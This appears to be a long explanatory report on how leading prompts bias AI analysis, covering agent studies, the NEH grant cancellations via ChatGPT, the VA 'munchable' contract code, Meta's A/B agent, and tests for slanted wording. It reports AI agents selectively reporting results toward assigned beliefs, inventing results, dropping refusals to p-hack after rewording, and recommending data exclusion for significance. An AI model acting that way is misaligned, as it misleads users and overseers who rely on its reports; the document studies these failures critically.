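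Asking for the strongest positive case rarely led to an overly positive reading, which the judge found in only 5 of the 480 responses. When the study was too small to show whether there was an effect, the judge marked all 30 responses to that prompt as wrong, but mostly because they were too confident that there was *no* effect. Asking only for weaknesses shifted responses more in the intended direction, and the judge marked 29 of 30 responses about the real effect as unduly sceptical.

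However, the judge's labels aren't very reliable. It also marked all 30 of those sceptical responses as differing only in tone, a label reserved for responses that reach essentially the correct conclusion, so it gave at least 29 responses two contradictory labels. The experiment still suggests that Claude Code's verdicts were so easy to steer because it had dozens of estimates to choose from, whereas Balani and Panda's model had one short set of results to describe.

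### Stating a belief

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, but didn't tell them to confirm that belief. This changed which countries and models the agents used but hardly changed their average estimates. Verdicts of "support" rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, differences that chance could easily explain.

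Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They used the same immigration question and three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs, each a short paragraph based on a real position in the literature. Every agent received one of these beliefs and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. With 20 agents per belief, the experiment produced 160 reports.

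Each agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. It fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could use earlier results to choose the next models. It then picked one of its 100 specifications to report.

On all four questions, the reported results moved towards the assigned beliefs. For immigration, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers who held those beliefs. Statistical significance is measured by Z, the estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. Agents with opposing beliefs differed in Z by 5.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

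A gap of 0.008 remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection to people's attitudes. The agents' choices can therefore create some disagreement from noise alone. But the gap was more than twice as large in the real data, so the agents also seem to have exploited real patterns that pointed in different directions.

In the logs, agents assigned opposing beliefs had nearly identical results after the first round, and the gap then grew with each round. In one case, two agents got essentially the same negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to other differences between countries and adjusted for those differences. Either response is defensible, but the bias comes from scrutinising only the results that conflict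 with the assigned belief.

The pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration by recent arrivals. Analyses that did so tended to produce positive results, while those that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to produce negative ones. When choosing one specification to report, agents on both sides picked results closer to their assigned belief than the average of their last-round results.

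Reviewers had little chance of spotting this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rates for opposing beliefs didn't differ significantly. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and a majority of the panel passed 31 of them (78%). The experts agreed with each other only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect), so passing is not strong evidence of quality. They also saw only a summary of the final specification, roughly what a published article provides, so they could hardly object to how the agent chose it over the analyses it discarded. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read the whole record and failed over half of the confirmation-seeking runs, but those runs also used much more blatant prompts, so the two pass rates aren't directly comparable.

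Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that compares a reported result with others that analysts could have obtained from the same data. They collect thousands of specifications from agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, remove those that fail review, and calculate

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results ≤ t, share of results ≥ t)

where t is the reported result. If only 1% of the results are as high as t or higher, m is 0.02. A p-value asks how unusual a result would be if the data had come out differently, and an m-value asks how unusual it is among different analyses of the same data.

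Among the human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It's also consistent with people analysing data differently from agents, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that no agent had tried. An analysis with a low m-value is unusual, which is a reason to ask how the researcher chose it, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

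### Asking for a significant result

A user can also ask outright for a significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, both agents gave stable estimates by default and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. Some rewordings of the request weakened those refusals, and the agents then searched through specifications. How much the estimates grew depended on how many choices the study's design left open.

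Leading prompts can also bias the analysis of randomised experiments, even though these usually leave fewer choices than observational studies. The largest of the three gaps in Bertran and colleagues' study, 66 points, came from a randomised trial. Agents still had to decide, for example, how to handle recorded times of zero and which characteristics to adjust for. Bertran and colleagues suspect that the gaps differed because the underlying effects differed in strength.

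Agents also often report false positives when the prompt only asks for an interesting result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four recent agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data in which every true effect was zero. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, instead of the expected 5%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. Running between about 15 and 76 independent tests and reporting the best one would produce the same range of rates.

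The word "compelling" favours finding something over finding nothing, though it doesn't favour a particular hypothesis. Asking an agent to explore data in this way is fine if the user treats the result as an idea to test on new data. It is a mistake, however, to read the p-value as though the agent had run only one test.

To measure how strongly an agent selects for significance, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on random subsets of the data and calculate

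λ = chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this low / overall chance of choosing it

If λ is 1, the agent would have chosen the same analysis regardless of the result. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 should be 0.06, which is no longer significant. On data from a classic study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result was favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it has avoided p-hacking is therefore a weak safeguard.

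Pressure to deliver something can also mislead agents when the right answer is that the work can't be done. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published results, including some whose data or code was missing. On the tasks with missing material, a confirmatory prompt cut Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Average accuracy across all tasks rose slightly for Claude Code and by 12 points for Codex, so an overall score would have hidden the problem. Codex's resistance in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment evidently doesn't extend to every task.

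### Why the studies find the effect in different places

| Study | What the prompt did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Asked for support | Verdicts, and p-values in two of three datasets |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Asked for support | Claude Code's verdicts, with little change in estimates |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Assigned a belief | Specifications, with little change in estimates or verdicts |
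| Miao and colleagues | Assigned a belief | Specifications and reported estimates |
| Asher and colleagues | Asked for significance | Nothing under direct requests; estimates after some rewordings |

The sharpest conflict is between the two studies that assigned a belief, since both used the immigration question. Much of it may come from what they counted as the estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues took the one the agent chose to report. If an agent runs 50 analyses and reports the most convenient, its choice changes the reported estimate but not the average. The agents could therefore have behaved in much the same way in both studies, even though they seemed to steer the verdict in one and the estimate in the other.

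This doesn't explain why the results in Miao and colleagues' experiment diverged before the agents chose what to report. The experiment's design probably encouraged the divergence, because every agent had to go through ten rounds and could see its earlier results. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a plan at the start, which may have limited the divergence, although Claude Code ran far more analyses than it had planned.

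The studies also made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt. If opposing beliefs move the estimate equally far in opposite directions, the first comparison will show twice the difference of the second. The smaller difference is easy to miss with only 20 runs per prompt.

The choice of model is a less convincing explanation for why a hopeful or sceptical prompt mattered so little in Bertran and colleagues' study. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4. They also found similar gaps when they told all agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so Bertran and colleagues' fixed definitions don't explain the small effect.

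### What assigned instructions leave out

These experiments show how an agent responds to certain prompts, but not how often people write them. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers would need a sample of these users' prompts to learn how many ask for support or for something compelling. Companies such as Meta also have agents for their own experiments, so academics are only some of the users.

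Most of the prompts about belief also differ from ordinary use because they assigned the belief to the agent, whereas a user would say "I think immigration reduces support for welfare". An agent told to act as a believer may search for supportive results only because it is playing that role. Sycophancy towards a user who states the same belief could have a weaker or stronger effect.

Real users also keep working with the agent after the first message. They see a disappointing result, ask whether the agent has tried dropping the outliers, and look again. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately exclude these follow-ups because they can rerun an agent on new subsets of the data, but not the person using it. Such a user may catch mistakes that an unattended agent would leave in, or may introduce the selection that a well-behaved agent avoids.

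A user can even get a report that supports the hypothesis by rerunning the same neutral prompt. Claude Code concluded "support" in 2 of its 20 neutral runs on the immigration data. If the true rate is 10%, someone who runs the prompt ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one such report. Ten runs would cost about $17 at the roughly $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid.

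## Court records, reporting and company accounts of systems in use

People write leading prompts at work as well as in experiments. We know from a lawsuit, a news investigation and a company's own paper what people asked three systems in use and much of what happened to the answers.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that President Trump had created that January, chose which grants to cancel. Neither had worked in government before.

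Grantees and several scholarly associations sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the case, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. ChatGPT's role could easily have stayed hidden, because the government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. It handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

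NEH staff had reviewed the grants before DOGE arrived. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", so staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. According to *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, the instructions required staff to decide whether each grant *promoted* any of these things.

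Staff were applying the president's orders, so their ratings weren't a neutral baseline. They rated one book "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of land from Indigenous people. Even so, they marked 1,162 grants "not applicable", and Fox then put those grants to ChatGPT.

### What the prompt asked

Fox pasted each grant's short description under the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to respond "factually" in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The version in ACLS's filing has another line banning the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

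The biggest change from the staff review is the threshold, which drops from promoting DEI to having any link to it. A documentary about a massacre of Black Americans can relate to DEI without promoting it, so a grant could truthfully get "not applicable" from staff and "yes" from ChatGPT. The word "factually" does little to prevent this, because even a very faint link is factual.

Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He testified that he himself counted a grant as DEI if it was about any particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, disagreed with several of the labels when lawyers showed them to him. The two men understood DEI differently, and a written definition would have exposed the disagreement before anyone lost a grant.

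The answer format made the problem worse. A language model writes from left to right, so ChatGPT had to choose "yes" or "no" before it wrote the explanation. Unless the model did some hidden reasoning first, the explanation could not have influenced the label and served to justify a choice already made. The 120-character limit also left little room to add that the link was marginal.

ChatGPT also received little information, only the description in the spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't look at the grant applications or the agency's reviews of them. A better question would not have fixed this, since nobody can reliably judge a project's main purpose from a few promotional sentences.

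The reasons ChatGPT gave suggest that different faults affected different grants.

| Grant | Reason given for "yes" | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre | The event affected Black civil rights | No definition, so the subject alone was enough |
| New pavilion at a whaling museum | The museum wanted an "inclusive" experience | Low threshold, met by one word in the description |
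| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany | The work celebrates Dutch colonial culture | No definition and a low threshold |
| History of plastics in American cities | The plastics industry influenced city officials | A model error under any sensible definition |

The last column is partly guesswork, because a reason written after the label may not be what produced the label. The plastics answer also used the banned phrase "this description", ran well past 120 characters and ended with the hashtag "#DEI", which the prompt had not requested. The length limit may have made the task resemble writing a social media post. A few lines of code could have caught the broken length rule and sent the answer to a person.

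Two grants involving veterans come close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT returned "yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "no" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. The reason given for the "no" was that the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon took this as evidence that ethnicity made the difference. That is the natural reading, but the two descriptions differed in other ways, and one pair is limited evidence. The "no" also shows that the prompt did not always produce a "yes".

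McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants, and then supplied them. The suspicion is reasonable, but the opinion doesn't present it as a finding. ChatGPT could have detected the repetition only if it had access to several requests at once, for example if Fox pasted them into one conversation. The words "at all" and the missing definition explain many of the strange answers without assuming that the model inferred anyone's motives.

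Fox's motives are easier to establish. He testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI". Before writing the prompt, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This search was leading even though it did not use a language model. As ACLS points out, the word list did not include "white" or "heterosexual".

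### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

Fortune reported that DOGE analysed 1,163 grants with ChatGPT and that 1,057 were flagged, which would be 91%. Both counts need correcting. The grant descriptions fill rows 2 to 1,163 of Fox's spreadsheet, so there were 1,162, and Fortune may have used the last row number as the total.

The opinion gives 1,057 as the number of grants that DOGE identified as related to DEI. ACLS explains that Fox reached this total by adding the grants that ChatGPT had flagged to those that staff had flagged earlier. Dividing it by the number of descriptions sent to ChatGPT therefore doesn't give the share for which ChatGPT answered "yes".

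The filings do allow a rough estimate. Fox and Cavanaugh separately reviewed about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If these were all among the 1,162, ChatGPT said "no" about 400 times and "yes" about 760 times, or 66%. The opinion's totals give a slightly lower figure. It reports about 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel and about 40 spared, so

unflagged grants ≈ 1,477 + 40 − 1,057 = 460

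That leaves about 700 "yes" answers, or 60%. Fox's spreadsheet is among the court exhibits that ACLS lists, so readers can try counting the answers to get the exact figure.

A rate of 60–66% is still remarkable for grants that staff had all marked "not applicable", but the difference can't be attributed entirely to the wording of the question. Staff and ChatGPT also had different ideas of DEI and different knowledge of the projects. Staff might have flagged hundreds more grants if asked about any relation to DEI "at all".

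The way Fox combined the two reviews pushed the total up further. He treated every grant that staff had rated low, medium or high as DEI without asking ChatGPT about it, and used ChatGPT only on the grants that staff had cleared. The second review could therefore add grants to the list but never remove one. A grant escaped the label only if both reviews cleared it, so if their errors were independent,

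combined specificity = specificity of staff × specificity of ChatGPT

Two reviews with specificities of 0.95 and 0.80 would have a combined specificity of 0.76, lower than either alone. An analyst who rechecks only the answers they dislike creates the same problem, even with a neutral prompt.

### From the spreadsheet to the letters

Fox's final spreadsheet had columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". He copied ChatGPT's explanation for each grant it had flagged into the second column word for word. Neither heading included the words "at all", so a grant with a faint link to DEI looked the same as a DEI project.

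McDonald received the list and noticed that some of the rationales were weak, though he did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On April 1 he emailed Fox that his staff considered the "not applicable" projects "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale plainly showed no DEI component, but accepted that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation.

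McDonald couldn't see the prompt, but he could see that the output was poor. He later testified that one rationale, for a project to digitise old anatomy books with liftable flaps, mischaracterised the grant. His check found errors but changed nothing, because he had no power over the result. This failure differs from that of the funder's manager, who trusts a table because the prompt is out of sight.

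The grantees learned even less. DOGE staff sent the termination letters and typed McDonald's signature on them. The version McMahon reproduces cites the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. A grantee whose study of Roman law had been labelled DEI could hardly point out the mistake, having no way to know about the label.

### Whose classification was it?

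The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification that had depended on viewpoint. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

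On May 7, 2026, the court ruled the mass termination unlawful on three grounds. The termination violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for views they were thought to hold. It violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end. Congress had also never given DOGE any authority over the grants.

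The prompt's wording mattered to the ruling mostly as evidence. McMahon treated the question of whether a grant related "at all" to DEI as an ideological filter, and cited the incoherent rationales to show that nobody had seriously reviewed them. The ruling was not against leading prompts themselves, because a carefully worded prompt that accurately identified grants expressing support for DEI would have raised the same First Amendment problem.

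The missing definition of DEI came closest to mattering in itself on the issue of equal protection. Because Fox hadn't defined DEI, ChatGPT used its own criterion, and in hundreds of cases its rationale was simply that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. Fox agreed with that criterion when lawyers asked him about it, so defining DEI himself would probably not have reduced the legal problem, even though it would have made the prompt clearer.

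McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The Spokesman-Review reported in *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* that the order did not require immediate payment. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ACLS told grantees to keep filing for reinstatement, because the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal.

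### Would a neutral prompt have saved the grants?

Few of the flagged grants would probably have survived without the flag. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that unflagged grants were wasteful too, and cancelled them unless they fitted the administration's priorities. Only about 40 of the 400–460 unflagged grants survived. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a "yes" on DEI cut a grant's chance of survival from about 10% to zero.

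If a neutral prompt had turned all 700–760 of ChatGPT's "yes" answers into "no", and those grants had survived at the same rate as the others marked "no", about 70 more would have been spared. Even that may be too many, because the exceptions went largely to particular subjects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. The prompt's wording affected the reason attached to each grant much more than it affected whether the grant was cancelled.

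Even with the prompt, the answers, the spreadsheets and the testimony of the people involved, it is hard to say how much damage the wording did. Researchers could partly measure its effect by sending the same descriptions to a model with a neutral question and counting how many labels change. But they might not have access to the version of ChatGPT that Fox used, and rerunning the prompt would not show what Fox and Cavanaugh would have done with a shorter list.

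### The Veterans Affairs contracts

DOGE also used a language model to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former members of the US military. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote the code in early 2025. The news organisation ProPublica obtained it and published an investigation that June, along with an analysis of the prompts.

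The code prompted the model to judge whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The model applied that label to more than 2,000 contracts. One advantage of "munchable" over "DEI" in a prompt is that it has no settled meaning in government contracting, so the model has to rely on the prompt's rules instead of a familiar idea.

Unlike Fox, Lavingia supplied rules. Direct patient care was not munchable, but services "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were, and so was work that the department's own employees could easily do. These rules depend on terms that the prompt left undefined. A contract to maintain hospital equipment could be one layer from a patient or three, depending on how one counts. A model also cannot determine from a contract whether the department has employees with the time and skill to take over the work.

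Part of the prompt also openly favoured cancellation. It instructed the model to be "more aggressive" about termination for one common type of contract, in which the government orders services as needed, unless the contract was for core medical services or benefits. This instruction makes "munchable" the safer answer without giving the model any new facts about a contract or a rule for deciding doubtful cases.

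Several of the worst errors, however, had causes other than slanted wording. The code passed the model only about the first 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 words) of each document. Government contracts often run much longer, and the opening pages can be mostly standard forms. The model also had to extract each contract's value from the text. It output $34 million for more than a thousand contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000.

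| What went wrong | Kind of fault | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Layers removed" had no definition | Prompt | Say what counts as a layer, with examples |
| "More aggressive" favoured cancellation | Prompt | Delete it, or state the rule it stands for |
| The model could not know what employees could do | Missing data | Supply staffing information, or ask somebody who has it |
| The model saw only the start of each document | Data preparation | Send the sections that describe the work |
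| Contract values were badly wrong | Model, and a needless task | Look the values up in federal spending records |

Rewriting the prompt in neutral language would have fixed the first two problems but not the others. If the department had used a better model and sent it every page, the model would still have had to guess what "layers removed" meant, though it might have guessed more consistently. We can't tell from the flagged contracts how many labels each fault changed, because all of the faults were present in the same run.

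Lavingia acknowledged mistakes in the code and said that nobody should run it and just do what it recommended. His main defence was that people reviewed every contract before the department terminated it. A false label does no harm if a competent reviewer catches it. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that had been cancelled, but a cancellation doesn't show that the reviewer relied on the label, because the department may have had good reasons of its own.

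The value of such a review depends on what information the reviewers had. A reviewer who read the whole contract and spoke to the hospital using it could overrule the model with some confidence, but one who saw only a short summary and the word "munchable" would mostly be checking whether the summary agreed with the label. Reviewers who started from the flagged list would also never see wasteful contracts that the model had missed.

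### Meta's agent for product experiments

Fox and Lavingia each ran a fixed prompt over a long list of records. At Meta, employees talk to an agent about their own A/B tests, so each can lead it in a different way. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows people different versions of a product and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes what the team learned from building and running the agent.

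The central design rule is that the language model only selects which procedures to run and in what order, while ordinary code computes every number it reports. A template blocks any shared report unless every section is filled in and every table and figure traces back to a tool's output. When asked for a daily morning summary, the agent first finds which dates have data, then requests results for those dates and checks the health of the experiment. It must repair any report that the template rejects.

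These measures protect well against invented results, which were a serious problem when Bertran and colleagues gave their agents confirmation-seeking prompts, but they don't prevent selective use of real data. Daley and colleagues report that in "a number of sessions" the agent recommended techniques for p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another said that the result would be significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for a valid reason to drop it. Users occasionally got what they wanted, and a conclusion reached this way can be wrong even when the code computes the p-value correctly.

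The first request does more damage than it may seem to. A four-week experiment contains 22 different seven-day periods. If the product change has no effect and the days are independent, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The other 18 periods overlap with those weeks but raise the chance further. The user needs only one of them, and the agent can check them all in seconds. Daley and colleagues point out that an analyst's limited time used to restrict this kind of search.

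The second request is harder to judge, because dropping a date is sometimes right. The same agent once took ten minutes to discover that a metric was being counted twice on days when versions of an experiment changed over. Excluding those days would be sensible whichever way it changed the result. The user's request is a problem because they started with the date whose removal gave a significant result, then looked for a reason to remove it. A neutral request would be to find every day with a data fault, without mentioning how excluding any of them would affect the result.

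Meta now audits completed sessions for this behaviour, looking for requests and suggestions to search across metrics or periods for a significant result, exclude data after the results are known, or extend an experiment after somebody has looked at the results. Extending an experiment this way makes false positives more likely, even though more data is usually better. If there is no real effect and a team tests after each of four equal batches of data, stopping as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false positive is about 13% instead of 5%.

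The audit allows people to search freely while debugging, but decisions to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began. This distinction is sensible because the same question can be harmless in debugging but misleading in a launch decision. To apply it, the auditor has to know what the user did with the answer, which may not be in the session.

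Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions the audit flagged, how often it was right or whether the behaviour became rarer, so the paper doesn't yet show that the audits work. An audit of completed sessions also comes too late to stop a user from seeing the favourable number. The paper is still good evidence that users give the agent leading prompts and that it sometimes produces the answer they favour, especially as a company has little reason to invent such a flaw in its own product.

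The evidence for strict output rules is somewhat better. When Meta connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill and no tool output to cite, the share of its answers that a language model judged correct fell noticeably. But the forum questions may also have been harder, so the missing rules might not explain the whole drop.

### How often people ask leading questions

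Meta could measure this, but its published figures cover what people use the agent for, not how they phrase their requests. Fetching and analysing results accounts for 45% of use, checks on the health of experiments for 20% and questions about what metrics mean for 15%. The rest is exporting data, troubleshooting and general questions. Daley and colleagues were surprised by how mundane the uses were. But someone fetching a result can still make a leading request, such as asking for the best week, and these categories wouldn't show it.

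The best evidence on ordinary users comes from research on how people search for information. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The Narrow Search Effect and How Broadening Search Promotes Belief Updating*, asked people what they believed about topics such as the health effects of caffeine, then had them write their own search terms. Depending on the topic, about a tenth to a third of the terms leaned towards what the person already believed. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful might search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects".

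Few participants said they were deliberately trying to confirm their beliefs, so leading queries are probably often unintentional. An analyst who types "Is this a climate project?" may also be leading the model without meaning to. The search terms people chose also affected their conclusions. People revised their beliefs more when the researchers gave them broader results, for instance by changing how a search tool handled the query.

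The range of a tenth to a third may not apply to data pipelines. People in these studies were writing quick searches for themselves. An analyst preparing a prompt for 10,000 records may draft it carefully and show it to a colleague, which should make accidental leading less common. But the analyst's budget or promotion may depend on the answer, which is rarely true of personal searches and could encourage leading prompts. The rate per prompt also doesn't measure the full effect, since a single leading prompt in a pipeline can affect every record.

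Counting publicised cases won't give a better estimate of how common leading prompts are. The humanities prompt became public because the people who lost money could sue, and because a judge refused to accept 27 documents as the full record. The Veterans Affairs prompt became public because journalists obtained the code. If a leading prompt had slightly inflated a funder's climate portfolio, nobody would have had much reason to ask to see it. Neutral prompts also rarely make the news, so careful analysts are undercounted too. A random sample of the prompts that organisations run would avoid this problem, because it would include the ones nobody has complained about.

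## Tests that detect and reduce leading wording

Organisations that never publish their prompts can still test them. The best time is before the full run, when the wording is easy to change and nobody has acted on the total.

### The paired wording test

A paired wording test runs the same records under wordings that favour opposite answers and compares the labels. Suppose the funder's analyst drafts a prompt that begins "We are compiling our climate portfolio" and asks which fits the project better, (A) climate as the main purpose or (B) something else. The options are balanced, but the opening sentence suggests which answer the funder wants. The test has six steps.

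1. Draw a random sample, say 200 of the 10,000 descriptions. Hand-picked examples tend to be clear cases, which rarely flip.
2. Write a mirror image of the draft that favours the other answer, such as "We are removing projects that don't belong in our climate portfolio". Also write a neutral version without any opening sentence.
3. Vary which option comes first and which letter stands for it, using the same arrangements for all three wordings.
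4. Run each wording five times on every record and keep the most common label. Then repeat the neutral runs to see how many labels change by chance.
5. Count the records whose label changes between wordings, and note the direction of each change.
6. Give those records to people who have the definition but haven't seen the model's labels.

This takes 4,000 calls to the model, less than half as many as the full run. The table shows some invented results.

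| Draft | Neutral | Mirror image | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Climate | Climate | 14 |
| Climate | Climate | Other | 8 |
| Climate | Other | Other | 26 |
| Other | Other | Climate | 2 |
| Other | Other | Other | 150 |

With the draft prompt, the model labels 48 projects (24%) as climate projects, compared with 22 (11%) with the neutral version and 16 (8%) with the mirror image. The label changed with the wording for 36 projects, or 18% of the sample. If repeating the neutral runs changed only 4 labels, random variation between runs can't explain most of those changes.

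The direction of the flips also matters. Here 34 of the 36 went the way the wording pushed, so the draft is leading. If they had split evenly, it would be fragile but not leading. Most sycophancy studies report a single flip rate, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). That rate would be 18% in both cases.

The draft yields 26 more climate projects in the sample than the neutral version does, which would be about 1,300 more in the full batch. The analyst should delete the draft's opening sentence. If the people reading the 36 flipped projects find that most are flood defences, the definition also needs a rule about those. The analyst should then repeat the test on a fresh sample, because a prompt adjusted to suit these 200 records will look better on them than on the rest.

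Some leading prompts have no exact opposite. The closest opposite of "Does this project relate at all to climate change?" might be "Is this project entirely about climate change?", but a careful person would answer those two questions differently. If a model's answers flipped between them, that would reflect the change in meaning rather than bias from leading wording.

### Why one pair of phrases isn't enough

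The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the phrases the analyst chooses. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. When a model answered correctly, they named a wrong option, either as a possible answer or as the correct one, and asked again. Calling it correct made models choose it more often under all three phrasings tested, but the increase was 43 percentage points with one phrasing and 20 with another. In a separate test in Twi, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option on 34 of 48 questions, but on only 2 when the user's claim was paraphrased.

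They also tested an instruction to check the question independently, which an analyst might add to make a prompt neutral. It cut the share of models' answers that followed a suggestion from 54% to 27%, but it cut the share that followed a confident claim only from 75% to 67%. The gap between the two nearly doubled, from about 20 percentage points to 40. An analyst who compares two versions of a prompt and adds the instruction to only one is therefore testing two changes at once.

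Awuni and colleagues' results also show why option order needs to vary. Of 1,415 answers that were right the first time, only 611 were still right and readable when the researchers rearranged the options in a new conversation. The models were small, and many of them handle the tested languages poorly, so a frontier model labelling English text would probably do better.

### A score for the effect of opinions

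*SWAY* reduces a paired comparison to one number. For a chosen answer, such as "climate", the score is

S = log₁₀ [(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

where P₊ is the share of records that get this answer when the user favours it, P₋ is the share when the user opposes it, and τ is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. In the funder's example, S = log₁₀(0.24/0.08) ≈ 0.48, which means that the model chose "climate" three times as often under the draft as under the mirror image. A score of zero means that the opinion had no overall effect, and a negative score means that the model moved away from the user's view. The calculation needs neither correct answers nor a second model as judge.

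The score depends on which answer the analyst tracks. For "other", the same 200 projects give log₁₀(0.92/0.76) ≈ 0.08. The same number of flips produces a much higher score for a rare label than for a common one, so the score is hard to interpret without the counts.

The paper tested Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3, Gemma 3 4B and three Claude models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. The models judged who was at fault in personal disputes from Reddit, chose the better of two answers to a question, and answered contentious questions such as whether video games make kids smarter. On the disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral, meaning that a verdict was between 1.3 and 3.3 times as common when the prompt favoured it as when the prompt opposed it. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effect.

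A few extreme values distort the averages. Mistral scored 5.97 with that command when choosing between two answers. With 500 prompts, a score that high is possible only if Mistral never chose A when the user said the answer was certainly not A. That makes P₋ zero, so the score depends mostly on τ. If τ had been 0.01, the score would have been about 2. Without this one condition, Mistral's average on the dataset would fall from 1.35 to 0.93.

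Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06 on the contentious questions, which is close to neutral, but its scores for different phrasings ranged from −0.97 to 0.32. At −0.97, it gave an answer about nine times as often when the user opposed it. Parikh found a similar reversal with "right?", which would not show up on a scale that stops at zero.

### Telling the model to resist

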